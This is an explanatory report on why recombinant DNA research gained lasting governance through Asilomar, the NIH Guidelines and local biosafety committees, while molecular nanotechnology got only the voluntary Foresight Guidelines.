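# Why Biotechnology Built Risk-Governance Institutions and Molecular Nanotechnology Did Not

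## The two technologies and what counts as a governance institution

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, usually to copy the result inside a bacterium. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build products with machines that place molecules one by one. Both raised the fear that something from a laboratory might multiply outside it. In the United States, the fear about recombinant DNA led to federal rules within two years, and then to a system of local review committees that still operates. The fear about molecular nanotechnology led only to a set of voluntary guidelines. The comparison is relevant to any later technology, including artificial intelligence, whose developers want rules before an accident.

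### Recombinant DNA

Bacteria make proteins called restriction enzymes, which cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. Other enzymes join cut ends together. A biologist can use both kinds to cut a gene out of one organism's DNA and splice it into a carrier, such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own) or a virus that infects bacteria. Once the carrier is inside a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign gene each time it divides and may produce the protein the gene encodes. By the mid-1980s the drug company Eli Lilly was selling human insulin made by bacteria altered this way.

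The copying that made the technique useful also made it worrying. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in mice, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA might escape and infect laboratory workers, and Berg stopped before putting the DNA into the bacteria. Nobody knew how likely such an infection was, but the enzymes, viruses and bacteria were all available in the laboratory, and anyone with the right training could have finished the experiment.

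The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, still uses a definition of recombinant molecules close to the original idea. In its grant rules, *4.1.27 Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* defines a recombinant molecule as one that is made by joining nucleic acid molecules (DNA or RNA) and can replicate in a living cell. The rules now also cover chemically synthesized nucleic acids.

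### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined the proposal in a 1981 technical paper and made it widely known with his 1986 popular book, *Engines of Creation*. His argument in the book began with molecular biology. Cells already contain molecular machines, such as restriction enzymes, which cut DNA, and ribosomes, which build proteins from instructions encoded in RNA. If biochemists learned to design proteins at will, Drexler reasoned, they could make protein machines that build tougher machines from ceramic, metal or diamond. The tougher machines could then hold a reactive molecule against a workpiece and bond it at a chosen spot, repeatedly, under the control of a program. Drexler called them assemblers and expected that they could "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern" and build other assemblers.

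Drexler argued that existing molecular machines already serve a range of basic functions, and that engineers can combine parts with those functions into complex machines. He concluded that assemblers "definitely are feasible" and would arrive within ten to fifty years, which meant by 2036 at the latest. Ribosomes prove that some programmable molecular machines are possible, but they are much weaker evidence for machines that would work in a vacuum and build almost any design out of diamond. Nobody has yet built an assembler. When the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy surveyed the field in the mid-2010s, it found no scientific consensus on whether the technology is possible even in principle.

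Self-replication turned a manufacturing proposal into a catastrophe scenario. Drexler imagined a machine that could build a copy of itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 68 billion machines, provided that raw material did not run out. In the "grey goo" scenario, such replicators escape, feed on living matter, outcompete natural organisms and multiply until they have consumed the biosphere. The fear resembles the one about Berg's bacteria, except that the replicator is a machine and the threat is to the whole living world rather than a laboratory's staff.

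Drexler later replaced the swarms with a desktop apparatus. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded in 1986 to promote the ideas in the book, describes it as about the size of a microwave oven and says it would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished products of diamond and sapphire. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper on this design, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which the Foresight Institute announced to the press in *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004). According to a news report, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), they conceded in the paper that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, though runaway replicators remain possible under the laws of physics.

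The proposal still included replication after it dropped the swarms. A desktop factory could make the parts for more factories, and Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, projected production systems that double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). But the likely route to harm changed. Open Philanthropy reports that Drexler thinks grey goo could arise only by deliberate design, and that he and Phoenix both think other dangers are more likely and nearer. Open Philanthropy itself puts weapons first among the dangers, because a small group with such a factory might produce them cheaply and in large quantities.

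### Two fields under one name

In 1986 Drexler used "nanotechnology" and "molecular technology" interchangeably. By the early 2000s most people working under the name "nanotechnology" were doing something else. In *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, Keiper (2003) attributed much of the public confusion to scientists and engineers using one name for two distinct fields, one that might improve today's world and one that might "utterly remake or even destroy it".

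*The Ethics of Nanotechnology* (Khushf 2004) identifies three competing meanings of "nanotechnology": Drexler's assemblers, any work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres, and a definition between these two that the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative favoured. The broadest meaning includes most of chemistry and, arguably, all of biology. Federal funding, which was $774 million in 2003, went to nanotechnology in the broader senses, while Khushf knew of only one company, Zyvex, whose stated goal was to build assemblers.

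Nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes, are existing substances with structure below about 100 nanometres. They may be toxic, and regulators can test them for toxicity, but they cannot build anything, including copies of themselves. When a government agency regulates "nanotechnology", it nearly always means nanomaterials, so such a rule is not evidence that anyone governs the molecular nanotechnology described in Drexler's book.

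The Foresight Institute treats "molecular manufacturing" as another name for molecular nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy uses "molecular nanotechnology" only for the free-moving assemblers of 1986 and calls the later factories "atomically precise manufacturing." The distinction matters for judging feasibility but matters less for the history of governance, because the same small community advocated both designs and wrote the only guidelines for either.

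### Timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asks scientists to halt some recombinant DNA experiments until an international meeting can consider them. |
| 1975 | About 140 people, most of them biologists, meet at Asilomar in California and recommend conditions for resuming the work. |
| 1976 | NIH issues the first NIH Guidelines for recombinant DNA research. |
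| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation* and co-founds the Foresight Institute. |
| 1999 | The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing begin drafting the Foresight Guidelines. |
| 2004 | Phoenix and Drexler publish "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". |
| 2006 | Work on the Foresight Guidelines ends with their last version. |
| 2012 | NIH extends its Guidelines to synthetic nucleic acids. |
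| 2019 | NIH ends case-by-case review of human gene transfer by its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). |
| 2026 | NIH proposes a broader biosafety policy to replace the Guidelines. |

The nanotechnology advocates discussed safety early. The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators to *Engines of Creation*, and records that members of the Foresight Institute continued to debate regulation through the 1990s. They had been discussing the subject for thirteen years when the drafting began, while the biologists went from the call for a halt to the federal rules in about two years.

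### Five tests

A risk-governance institution is a lasting body with rules, a way to make people follow them, and a procedure for revising them. To count as one, an arrangement has to pass five tests:

- An identifiable body issues or administers the rules.
- The rules bind someone, meaning that they apply to certain people or organizations whether or not those people like them.
- Some outside party holds a lever: it can withhold or impose something, such as funding, publication, a licence or liability, to secure compliance.
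- A known procedure exists for changing the rules.
- The arrangement keeps working after its founders have left or lost their part in it.

The NIH system passes all five tests. NIH issues the rules, and each institution that does the research must keep a standing institutional biosafety committee to review experiments. If an organization receives NIH support for recombinant work, the rules apply to every such project there, including those funded by others. If an organization breaks the rules, NIH may suspend or terminate its award, or require prior approval for all its recombinant projects. A company that takes no NIH money falls outside this system, which is why the test requires only that rules bind someone.

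NIH routinely revises the Guidelines. To bring synthetic nucleic acids under them, it published a proposal in the Federal Register, collected comments and held a public consultation before changing the text. Survival is the hardest test for a new institution to pass, though it is the easiest to check once decades have gone by. The RAC had advised NIH on the rules since the 1970s, but when NIH ended the RAC's review of individual gene-transfer protocols in 2019, the Guidelines and the local committees continued. NIH may now replace the Guidelines themselves, nearly fifty years after the first rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a successor policy that keeps both the local committees and the threat of losing funding. NIH also published a comparison of current and proposed requirements, the *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), and took comments until October 19.

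Some arrangements are harder to classify. The 1974 halt was a moratorium, an agreed stop to a named class of work until certain conditions were met. It had a named committee behind it, and scientists around the world complied. But it had no formal means of enforcement, and the committee meant it to last only until the international meeting. A moratorium can therefore succeed completely without being an institution, though it can pause work while people build one.

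The Foresight Guidelines fail for a different reason. They had named sponsors, and the drafters revised them over seven years. But the Foresight Institute wrote only that researchers and industry "should adopt appropriate self-imposed controls", and a laboratory that declined lost nothing. The drafters cited the NIH Guidelines as an example of self-regulation by the biotechnology community. That description fits how the biologists' rules began better than how they worked after 1976, when a funding agency backed them. The main sponsor of the Foresight Guidelines outlived the drafting, but that doesn't meet the survival test, which concerns a working system of rules and not the organization behind it. The Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013, by Open Philanthropy's figures, and its partner, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, had $2,194.

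A general regulator that happens to cover the technology is the hardest case to classify, because it may pass every test. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture regulate who may possess, use and transfer "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Their regulations cover experiments on a listed pathogen whether or not the work involves recombinant DNA. The programme is a risk-governance institution for dangerous agents, and it would exist in much the same form without recombinant DNA technology. For the comparison with nanotechnology, an institution counts only if someone made its rules with the technology in mind. Otherwise molecular nanotechnology would have had an institution all along, since some workplace or chemicals agency would presumably have authority over a desktop factory if one existed.

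This last distinction is not perfectly sharp. The policy that NIH proposed in 2026 would cover natural disease agents, toxins and prions as well as genetically modified organisms, which would move the NIH system some way toward general regulation. It still belongs on the biotechnology side of the comparison because it names genetic modification and relies on committees that exist because of recombinant DNA.

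### The question

Between 1974 and 1976, concern about recombinant DNA produced the beginnings of an arrangement that passes all five tests. From 1999 to 2006, concern about molecular nanotechnology produced a non-binding text, although the biologists' example was well known. This report asks why a governance institution came to exist in the first case and not in the second. A good answer could leave open whether the NIH Guidelines prevented any harm and whether molecular nanotechnology needed governing at all.

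There are five candidate explanations, and more than one could be correct. The two histories alone are not enough to tell which, because biology in 1974 and nanotechnology in 1999 differed in most of the proposed causes at once.

1. Field maturity: biologists could already do the experiments that worried them, whereas nobody could build an assembler, so only the biologists had present conduct to regulate.
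2. Scientific standing: leading figures in molecular biology raised the alarm about their own field, while most chemists and physicists regarded Drexler's proposal as speculative or wrong.
3. Outside pressure: funders, legislators and courts could make recombinant DNA researchers comply, and had no comparable reason or means to act on molecular nanotechnology.
4. Industry structure: rules are easier to establish when the people doing the work are few, known to one another and dependent on the same source of money.
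5. Visible incidents: a publicly known accident or alarming result creates a demand for rules that a hypothetical danger does not.

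## How recombinant DNA safety rules became a standing system

In 1971 Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into gut bacteria, and nobody had the job of reviewing the plan. His graduate student Janet Mertz described it that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and on 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former NIH director, Pollack also suggested that Berg put the genes into a virus that doesn't grow in human gut bacteria. Five years later, using organisms that would survive poorly outside the laboratory was half of the federal safety system.

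Berg asked other colleagues, and some told him that nobody should manipulate genes beyond a certain point until they knew more. That autumn he postponed the experiment. He also organized a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, held in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 100 scientists attended. They found no evidence that any known virus had caused a human cancer, even among the several million people who had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, the virus in Berg's experiment. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

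An NIH arrangement from the same period shows that private promises could be weak. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had hybrid viruses that carried SV40 genes and could reproduce on their own. He wanted to share them only with researchers who acknowledged the hazard and agreed to take precautions. NIH adopted this condition and had recipients sign a memorandum, but Fredrickson records that a number of them did not keep to it.

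### The letter and the moratorium

Joining DNA became much easier in 1972, when researchers in California found that a restriction enzyme called EcoRI leaves DNA with "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used the enzyme to join two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, someone in the audience called out that scientists could now combine any DNA.

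Two young researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. Only half a day of the conference remained. The next morning, in about half an hour, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine to set up a committee. They also voted to publish the request. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Norton Zinder, one of its members, said that if they had any guts they would "tell people not to do these experiments".

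In July 1974 they did. Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA.

The committee asked only that researchers "carefully weigh" plans to join other animal DNA to plasmids. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The moratorium was therefore narrow and had an end in sight, which probably made it easier to obey. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the committee had kept the moratorium's list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it, and that even researchers who disagreed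 with the moratorium complied.

The government chartered the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) on 7 October 1974, more than four months before the international meeting of biologists. The committee was to evaluate the hazards, find ways to limit the spread of recombinant molecules and devise guidelines. This meant an official body was already in place to receive whatever the meeting agreed.

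### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975, at the same conference centre. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told the participants at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They had good reason to doubt that they would. A working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, with safeguards for each class. A working group on animal viruses produced two pages, in which all but one member recommended proceeding mostly under existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. Lewis, the exception, accepted moderate-risk laboratories but wrote in a minority report that experiments with animal-virus DNA should wait until biologists had developed safer carriers. A day later the whole group accepted much of his position.

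Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, did much to break the deadlock by turning a safety requirement into a research problem, which this audience knew how to handle. He led a session on biological containment, the design of bacteria and carriers that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Biologists who worked on lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, stayed up that night and designed a safer version by morning.

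On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about liability and outside regulation. The organizers then spent the night drafting a statement. On the last morning, the participants agreed by an overwhelming show of hands that the pause was over and work should proceed with safeguards. They argued about the details until the lunch bell, when Berg called a vote on the whole statement as a provisional text. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, who protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

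The RAC held its first meeting the next day and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. A subcommittee then drafted the committee's own rules, and the full committee revised the draft in July. Most of the biologists who wrote in complained that the result was too lax, and a new subcommittee wrote another version. In December the committee compared all three versions and completed its rules by voting item by item. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing in February 1976, sent questions back to the committee and announced the NIH Guidelines on 23 June. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as the *Federal Register* notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* confirms. At first they bound only research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

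### Containment and the deferred experiments

The rules used two containment scales. Physical containment, rated P1 to P4, covered the laboratory and how people worked in it. Biological containment covered the organism that received the foreign DNA. For most experiments that organism was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, and the biological containment levels for it ran from EK1 to EK3.

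| Level | What a laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice, as in a hospital's diagnostic laboratory |
| P2 | P1, plus safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | P2, plus lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flows inward |
| P4 | An isolated facility, with all work done through glove ports in airtight cabinets |
| EK1 | K-12 with ordinary plasmids or viruses that met basic conditions |
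| EK2 | A weakened K-12 or carrier, with laboratory tests showing that the foreign DNA survives outside at a rate of at most one in 100 million |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals and other relevant environments have confirmed |

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explained why even EK1 offered some protection. K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy bowel, but it survives passage through the bowel and might transfer its plasmid to the bacteria that live there. Researchers therefore had to use plasmids that cannot transfer themselves. Such a plasmid could spread only if its host acquired a second plasmid that enables transfer from another bacterium, and then met a third bacterium able to receive it.

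Each kind of containment was meant to back up the other. Suppose an accident releases a thousand bacteria, near the upper end of what Singer described as typical. If the foreign DNA in each has a one in 100 million chance of surviving, it will survive in about one in 100,000 such accidents. This estimate depends on the survival figure, and Grace reports that the weakened bacteria were less crippled than people believed at the time.

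For some experiments the authors of the rules did not trust even P4 combined with high biological containment, because the consequences of a failure would be too great. Researchers were not to do the following:

- use DNA from the more dangerous classes of pathogen, such as smallpox virus or *Brucella*, or from tumour viruses of moderate risk;
- copy genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
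- make recombinants from plant pathogens that were likely to become more virulent or infect more species;
- release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment;
- give a microbe drug resistance that it was not known to acquire naturally, if that could compromise treatment of a disease;
- grow more than ten litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC made an exception.

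### A rat gene under the 1976 rules

Suppose a laboratory with NIH money wanted to find a rat gene by the "shotgun" method in late 1976. Its biologists would cut up all of the rat's DNA, splice the pieces into carriers, put the carriers into bacteria and look for the colony with the right piece. The experiment was not on the deferred list, but the biologists still had to be seeking knowledge or a benefit that conventional methods could not supply.

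They then looked up the source of the DNA. For mammals other than primates, the rules required P3 and EK2. The requirements were strict even for a harmless animal because a shotgun experiment copies the whole genome, including any viral genes hidden there. A working group at Asilomar had put all shotgun experiments on animal DNA in its highest hazard class. It suspected mammalian DNA most, because that DNA was more likely than any other to contain something that infects humans.

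P3 required a special room, and very few organisms qualified for EK2. The RAC advised on what each class of experiment required and, after examining survival data, on which combinations of bacterium and carrier qualified. The NIH director certified those that passed. By January 1977 he had certified one weakened strain for use with either of two plasmids, and one modified lambda virus. No combination had reached EK3. The laboratory's own institution had a biosafety committee (then usually called a biohazards committee), which checked the facilities, procedures and training to judge whether the laboratory met the requirements.

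The best-known early violation was a similar experiment. In early 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene in a plasmid called pBR322, which NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the bacteria once they realized this, and they repeated the work with a certified plasmid. NIH certified pBR322 a few months later, so the breach probably endangered nobody. But the system still failed, because neither the local committee nor NIH prevented the experiment.

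Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, committed a more serious violation. In 1980 he tried without authorization to use recombinant DNA to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, who had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. NIH appointed a committee of its own employees, which found that he had broken both the Guidelines and the federal rules protecting human subjects. The penalties affected his existing NIH grants and his ability to win new ones for three years.

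### How the rules loosened

NIH had deliberately set containment high in the 1976 guidelines, expecting to lower it as evidence came in. The most important evidence came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where experts agreed that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. This removed the main reason for many of the restrictions, but NIH took another eighteen months to change them. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an NIH official, lists the steps: a proposal in September 1977, a hearing in December, further scientific meetings, a second proposal that filled 136 pages of the Federal Register, 170 written responses, another hearing, and a new text on 22 December 1978.

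The delay arose partly because the original rules called for a review at least once a year but did not set out how to change them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, argued in his foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir that this was a bigger problem than the rules' strictness, because any proposed revision could look like a violation of a fixed code. He also thought that officials and members of Congress who seemed ready to create a new regulator may have slowed revision. Even Singer, who had co-signed the original letter of warning, complained by early 1979 that NIH was not relaxing the rules fast enough. Walters estimated that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed research by two or three years at most.

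The 1978 revision lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. It also added a procedure for changing the rules, which had been missing. Anyone could propose a change, NIH would publish it at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee would discuss it in public and vote, and a named official would publish a decision. NIH used this procedure about every three months over the following years, nearly always to loosen the rules.

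Outsiders gained a formal place at the same time. The RAC had begun with only scientists and added two lay members in 1976. It now grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. Every local committee had to include at least two members who represented the surrounding community and had no other tie to the institution.

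### The RAC's second career and the committees today

By 1980 the evidence looked so reassuring that some people, including several of the Asilomar organizers, wanted to abolish the RAC and turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code. Fredrickson and the RAC's new chair, the former congressman Ray Thornton, chose instead to relax the rules further and keep the committee. Walters judged that by about 1982 the committee had essentially finished the task the biologists had foreseen for it.

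The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) found a new role as researchers prepared to put recombinant DNA into patients. In 1984 and 1985, a RAC working group wrote a set of questions for judging such trials, and the first authorized human experiment followed in 1990. As the Food and Drug Administration built up its own expertise, the case for a second review weakened. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) recounts the agency's proposal to terminate the RAC. Opponents of the plan, including the American Society for Microbiology, helped save a smaller version of the committee. After NIH ended the RAC's review of individual trials in 2019, it renamed the committee and gave it a broader brief on emerging biotechnology.

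The local committees have survived these changes and now handle most of the oversight. Each institution registers its committee with NIH and updates the membership every year. The committee reviews covered experiments, including those on human participants, and cannot delegate a decision to a single member. It needs NIH's approval to lower the containment for a project. The institution must report significant problems, violations and research-related illnesses to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. Since June 2025, institutions have also had to publish the minutes of committee meetings, and NIH has published the members' names (University of Maine, *New NIH Transparency Guidance*, 2025).

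NIH began a wider revision in September 2025 and held regional listening sessions. In its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), it planned to publish a final policy in autumn 2026, to take effect six months later. Under the draft, a local committee could delegate low-risk reviews to one member or a few, but NIH would have to approve containment for new or emerging agents that have no established containment level. Each institution would need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance, valid for up to four years, and would have to post its incident reports online. NIH also proposes a separate, confidential database for near misses, and promises not to use voluntary reports for enforcement unless the incident led to an infection or an environmental release.

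### When the system passed each test

The NIH system did not pass all five tests for a risk-governance institution at once.

| Test | Earliest plausible date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable body | October 1974 | The government chartered the RAC |
| Rules that bind someone | February 1975 | The RAC adopted interim rules for federally supported laboratories |
| An outside lever | 1976 | NIH made the Guidelines a condition of its funding |
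| A known procedure for revision | December 1978 | NIH wrote one into the Guidelines |
| Survival without the founders | About 1981 | NIH kept the system although several founders wanted a voluntary code |

The dates for the rules and the lever are debatable, since a funding agency's interim rules already carry an implied threat, and the date for survival is also a judgement. But no reasonable choice of dates makes the system complete in 1976. That summer it had a new committee and strict rules, but no settled way to change them. Official backing set the biologists' rules apart at that stage, and the features that made them durable came later, while people were using them.

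### Whether it worked

Grace judged that the feared hazards were close to nonexistent, so the precautions probably did not prevent a disaster. But they were not foolish, because Grace found no strong argument for safety that the scientists who urged caution should have seen at the time, and many of those scientists thought a disaster unlikely anyway. She did find real benefits. Biochemists and geneticists had been moving into work with microbes without the training to handle them. Fredrickson describes viruses on open benches and researchers who moved cultures by sucking them into a pipette, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths. The new rules forced such laboratories to adopt safety training, which was useful regardless of how dangerous recombinant DNA was.

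Grace also credits the process with plausibly averting regulation. No other federal rules on recombinant DNA research followed, and the scientists kept rules that they had largely written and could relax quickly. Whether this was good for anyone else depends on who regulates such work better. How much Asilomar contributed is also hard to tell, because hearings, local disputes and several bills in Congress followed in the years after the meeting.

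If the danger had been real, whether the precautions were enough would have depended on how much harm a single escape could do. Grace gives the example of a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month, where better procedures halve the chance of an escape. If the organism gives people a brief stomach ache, the procedures prevent half of the harm. If a single escape would immediately devastate civilization, they delay the disaster by about a month.

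If containment procedures leave a one in two chance of an escape each month, the chance of a year without one is one half multiplied by itself twelve times, or about one in 4,000. Preventing some escapes is still useful if the organism is mild, but if an escape would be catastrophic, containment has to prevent all of them. The calculation assumes frequent escapes. If the original risk were one in 10,000 a year, halving it would cut the risk over a century from about 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, a real improvement even for a catastrophe. For the most dangerous organisms, then, either containment must make escapes very rare or researchers must not do the experiment. The 1976 rules used both methods.

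Grace was less sure that the biologists would have stopped a large part of their field if the evidence had called for it. They wanted to resume their experiments, and several noticed that people tended to think their own work safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had been about his own research.

### The narrow agenda

Critics objected to the guest list and the agenda during the meeting itself. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technology alone, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later complained, in a passage that Grace quotes, that the meeting considered only experiments scientists wanted to do, not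 commercial ventures or misuse. Another historian, Susan Wright, makes a sharper charge in *Spineless again*, a post by Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter oversight. She argues that the meeting served to support an earlier decision to have NIH develop voluntary controls, and that the organizers therefore had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda.

The RAC's charter of October 1974 supports part of Wright's account, because it shows that NIH's role was settled before the Asilomar meeting. It doesn't explain why the organizers left topics out. Berg and Baltimore explain this by saying that the meeting succeeded because they restricted it to scientific questions. They point to stem-cell research, where a similar process failed because people disagreed about ethics rather than hazards.

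Their reply convincingly explains how the participants reached agreement in four days, but it answers the critics less well because it does not show that anyone dealt with the excluded questions elsewhere. One working group did warn about military uses and recommend an international ban. The lay and community members who joined the committees after 1978 also partly addressed the complaint about who decides, although the scientists had already written the first rules by then.

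Money was another source of suspicion. Stanford and the University of California were seeking a patent on the joining technique. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), one of the organizers learned of the application before the meeting but kept quiet, fearing that the news would make the exercise look like a way to profit. If this second-hand account is right, the participants did not know something relevant to how outsiders would judge them.

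These arguments returned at Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. In *Money and murder*, a reappraisal in *Nature*, Cobb (2025) noted that people often cite the meeting as proof that science can regulate itself. Cobb has also criticized the decision to leave biological weapons off the agenda. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argued that the meeting's legacy lies in its approach to self-regulation and not in any specific rules. That may be true of its reputation, but in American laboratories the more tangible legacy is a set of committees that a funding agency requires, which goes well beyond self-regulation.

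In February 2025 a broader group met for "The Spirit of Asilomar". The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* page lists biological weapons, artificial intelligence and the use of organisms outside containment among the meeting's topics. An organizer of the sessions on that last topic argued in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the biologists of 1975 equated physical containment with safety, and that this idea no longer works for engineered crops or for microbes meant to clean up pollution. In 1976 NIH could simply tell researchers not to release such organisms. Its 2026 draft covers only laboratory research, so it leaves deliberate release to other agencies.

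## The nanotechnology guidelines that nobody had to follow

From 19 to 21 February 1999, a group met in Monterey, California, a few miles from Asilomar, to draft safety rules for machines that nobody could build. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored the workshop. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) lists twelve participants, including Jacobstein, the chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing; Drexler; Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute; Ralph Merkle, who had designed a layout for a molecular factory; and Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee.

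The group wanted organizations that sponsored work on molecular nanotechnology to endorse and adopt the rules. Sponsors can refuse to pay for unsafe work, which is how NIH enforced the biologists' rules. The group also hoped to encourage self-regulation, teach researchers about the risks and eventually produce something useful to policymakers. The participants revised the draft among themselves and discussed it at Foresight meetings in May and November 1999. Merkle attached it to his testimony to Congress in June 1999.

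### Bill Joy's article

The participants were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when *Wired* ran "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. In the article, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could destroy humanity and that people should give up the most dangerous research, a policy he called relinquishment. Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, reported that the article was getting "a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated the warning on CNN. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) reports that the writers Bill McKibben and Francis Fukuyama later joined Joy in calling for a moratorium.

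The drafters invited Joy to a session on the guidelines in May 2000. He suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to follow the rules. Jacobstein worked this and other comments into version 3.7, and the Foresight Institute released it in June as the first public version. The drafters had always meant to publish, but Joy's article probably hurried them, since they had revised the text privately for more than a year and it came out about two months after his article.

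The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) also presented the guidelines as an alternative to stopping development. In it, Merkle argued that open research in democratic countries would pre-empt secret development by undemocratic ones. The drafters added that a ban that worked on everyone might avoid the risks, but one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. This is a weak argument for voluntary guidelines, because anyone willing to evade a ban would also ignore them.

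The argument better supports building defences, and Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist who helped revise the guidelines, used it that way. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Freitas (2006) argued that attempts to block research would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups who might develop countermeasures. Joy had objected in 2000 that a defensive shield against replicators looked too dangerous to deploy. But Freitas had himself proposed a ban in 2000, an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate on their own, with an exception for computer simulations. Unlike the biologists' moratorium of 1974, it would not have required researchers to give up any work, because none of them could do the forbidden experiment.

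### From a ban to a scorecard

Version 3.7 of the Foresight Institute's guidelines was divided into general principles, principles for development and guidelines for design. Its central rule was that "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The drafters merely "discouraged" mutation outside sealed laboratories and designs in which replicating machines could evolve. They wanted developers to share the ability to build such systems only with responsible parties who had agreed to use the guidelines. They thought companies and governments that refused to use the guidelines should, "if possible", have worse access to patents, technology and markets.

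According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the physicist Freeman Dyson thought the rules might be a little too cautious but noted that people could relax them later, as the biologists had done with their own.

In 2004, Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines for version 4 as three scorecards, a format he took from quality programmes in industry. Users scored themselves from 0 to 5 on each item.

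| Scorecard | Items | Top score | Examples of what earned points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 8 | 40 | Considering environmental effects in advance; designing factories without self-replicating machines |
| Industry | 8 | 40 | Keeping audit trails; encrypting the instructions that control a machine |
| Governments | 11 | 55 | Regulating each kind of nanotechnology according to its risk; supporting insurance discounts for firms that comply |

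Seven of the eight industry items in the Foresight Institute's scorecard concerned self-replicating machines or molecular manufacturing, and no company had built either. A firm that made carbon nanotubes could reasonably have given itself most of the 40 points without changing anything. Only the remaining item, which called for toxicity studies and for protecting workers from inhaled particles, applied to such a firm's daily work. The scorecards had no pass mark and set no consequence for a low score.

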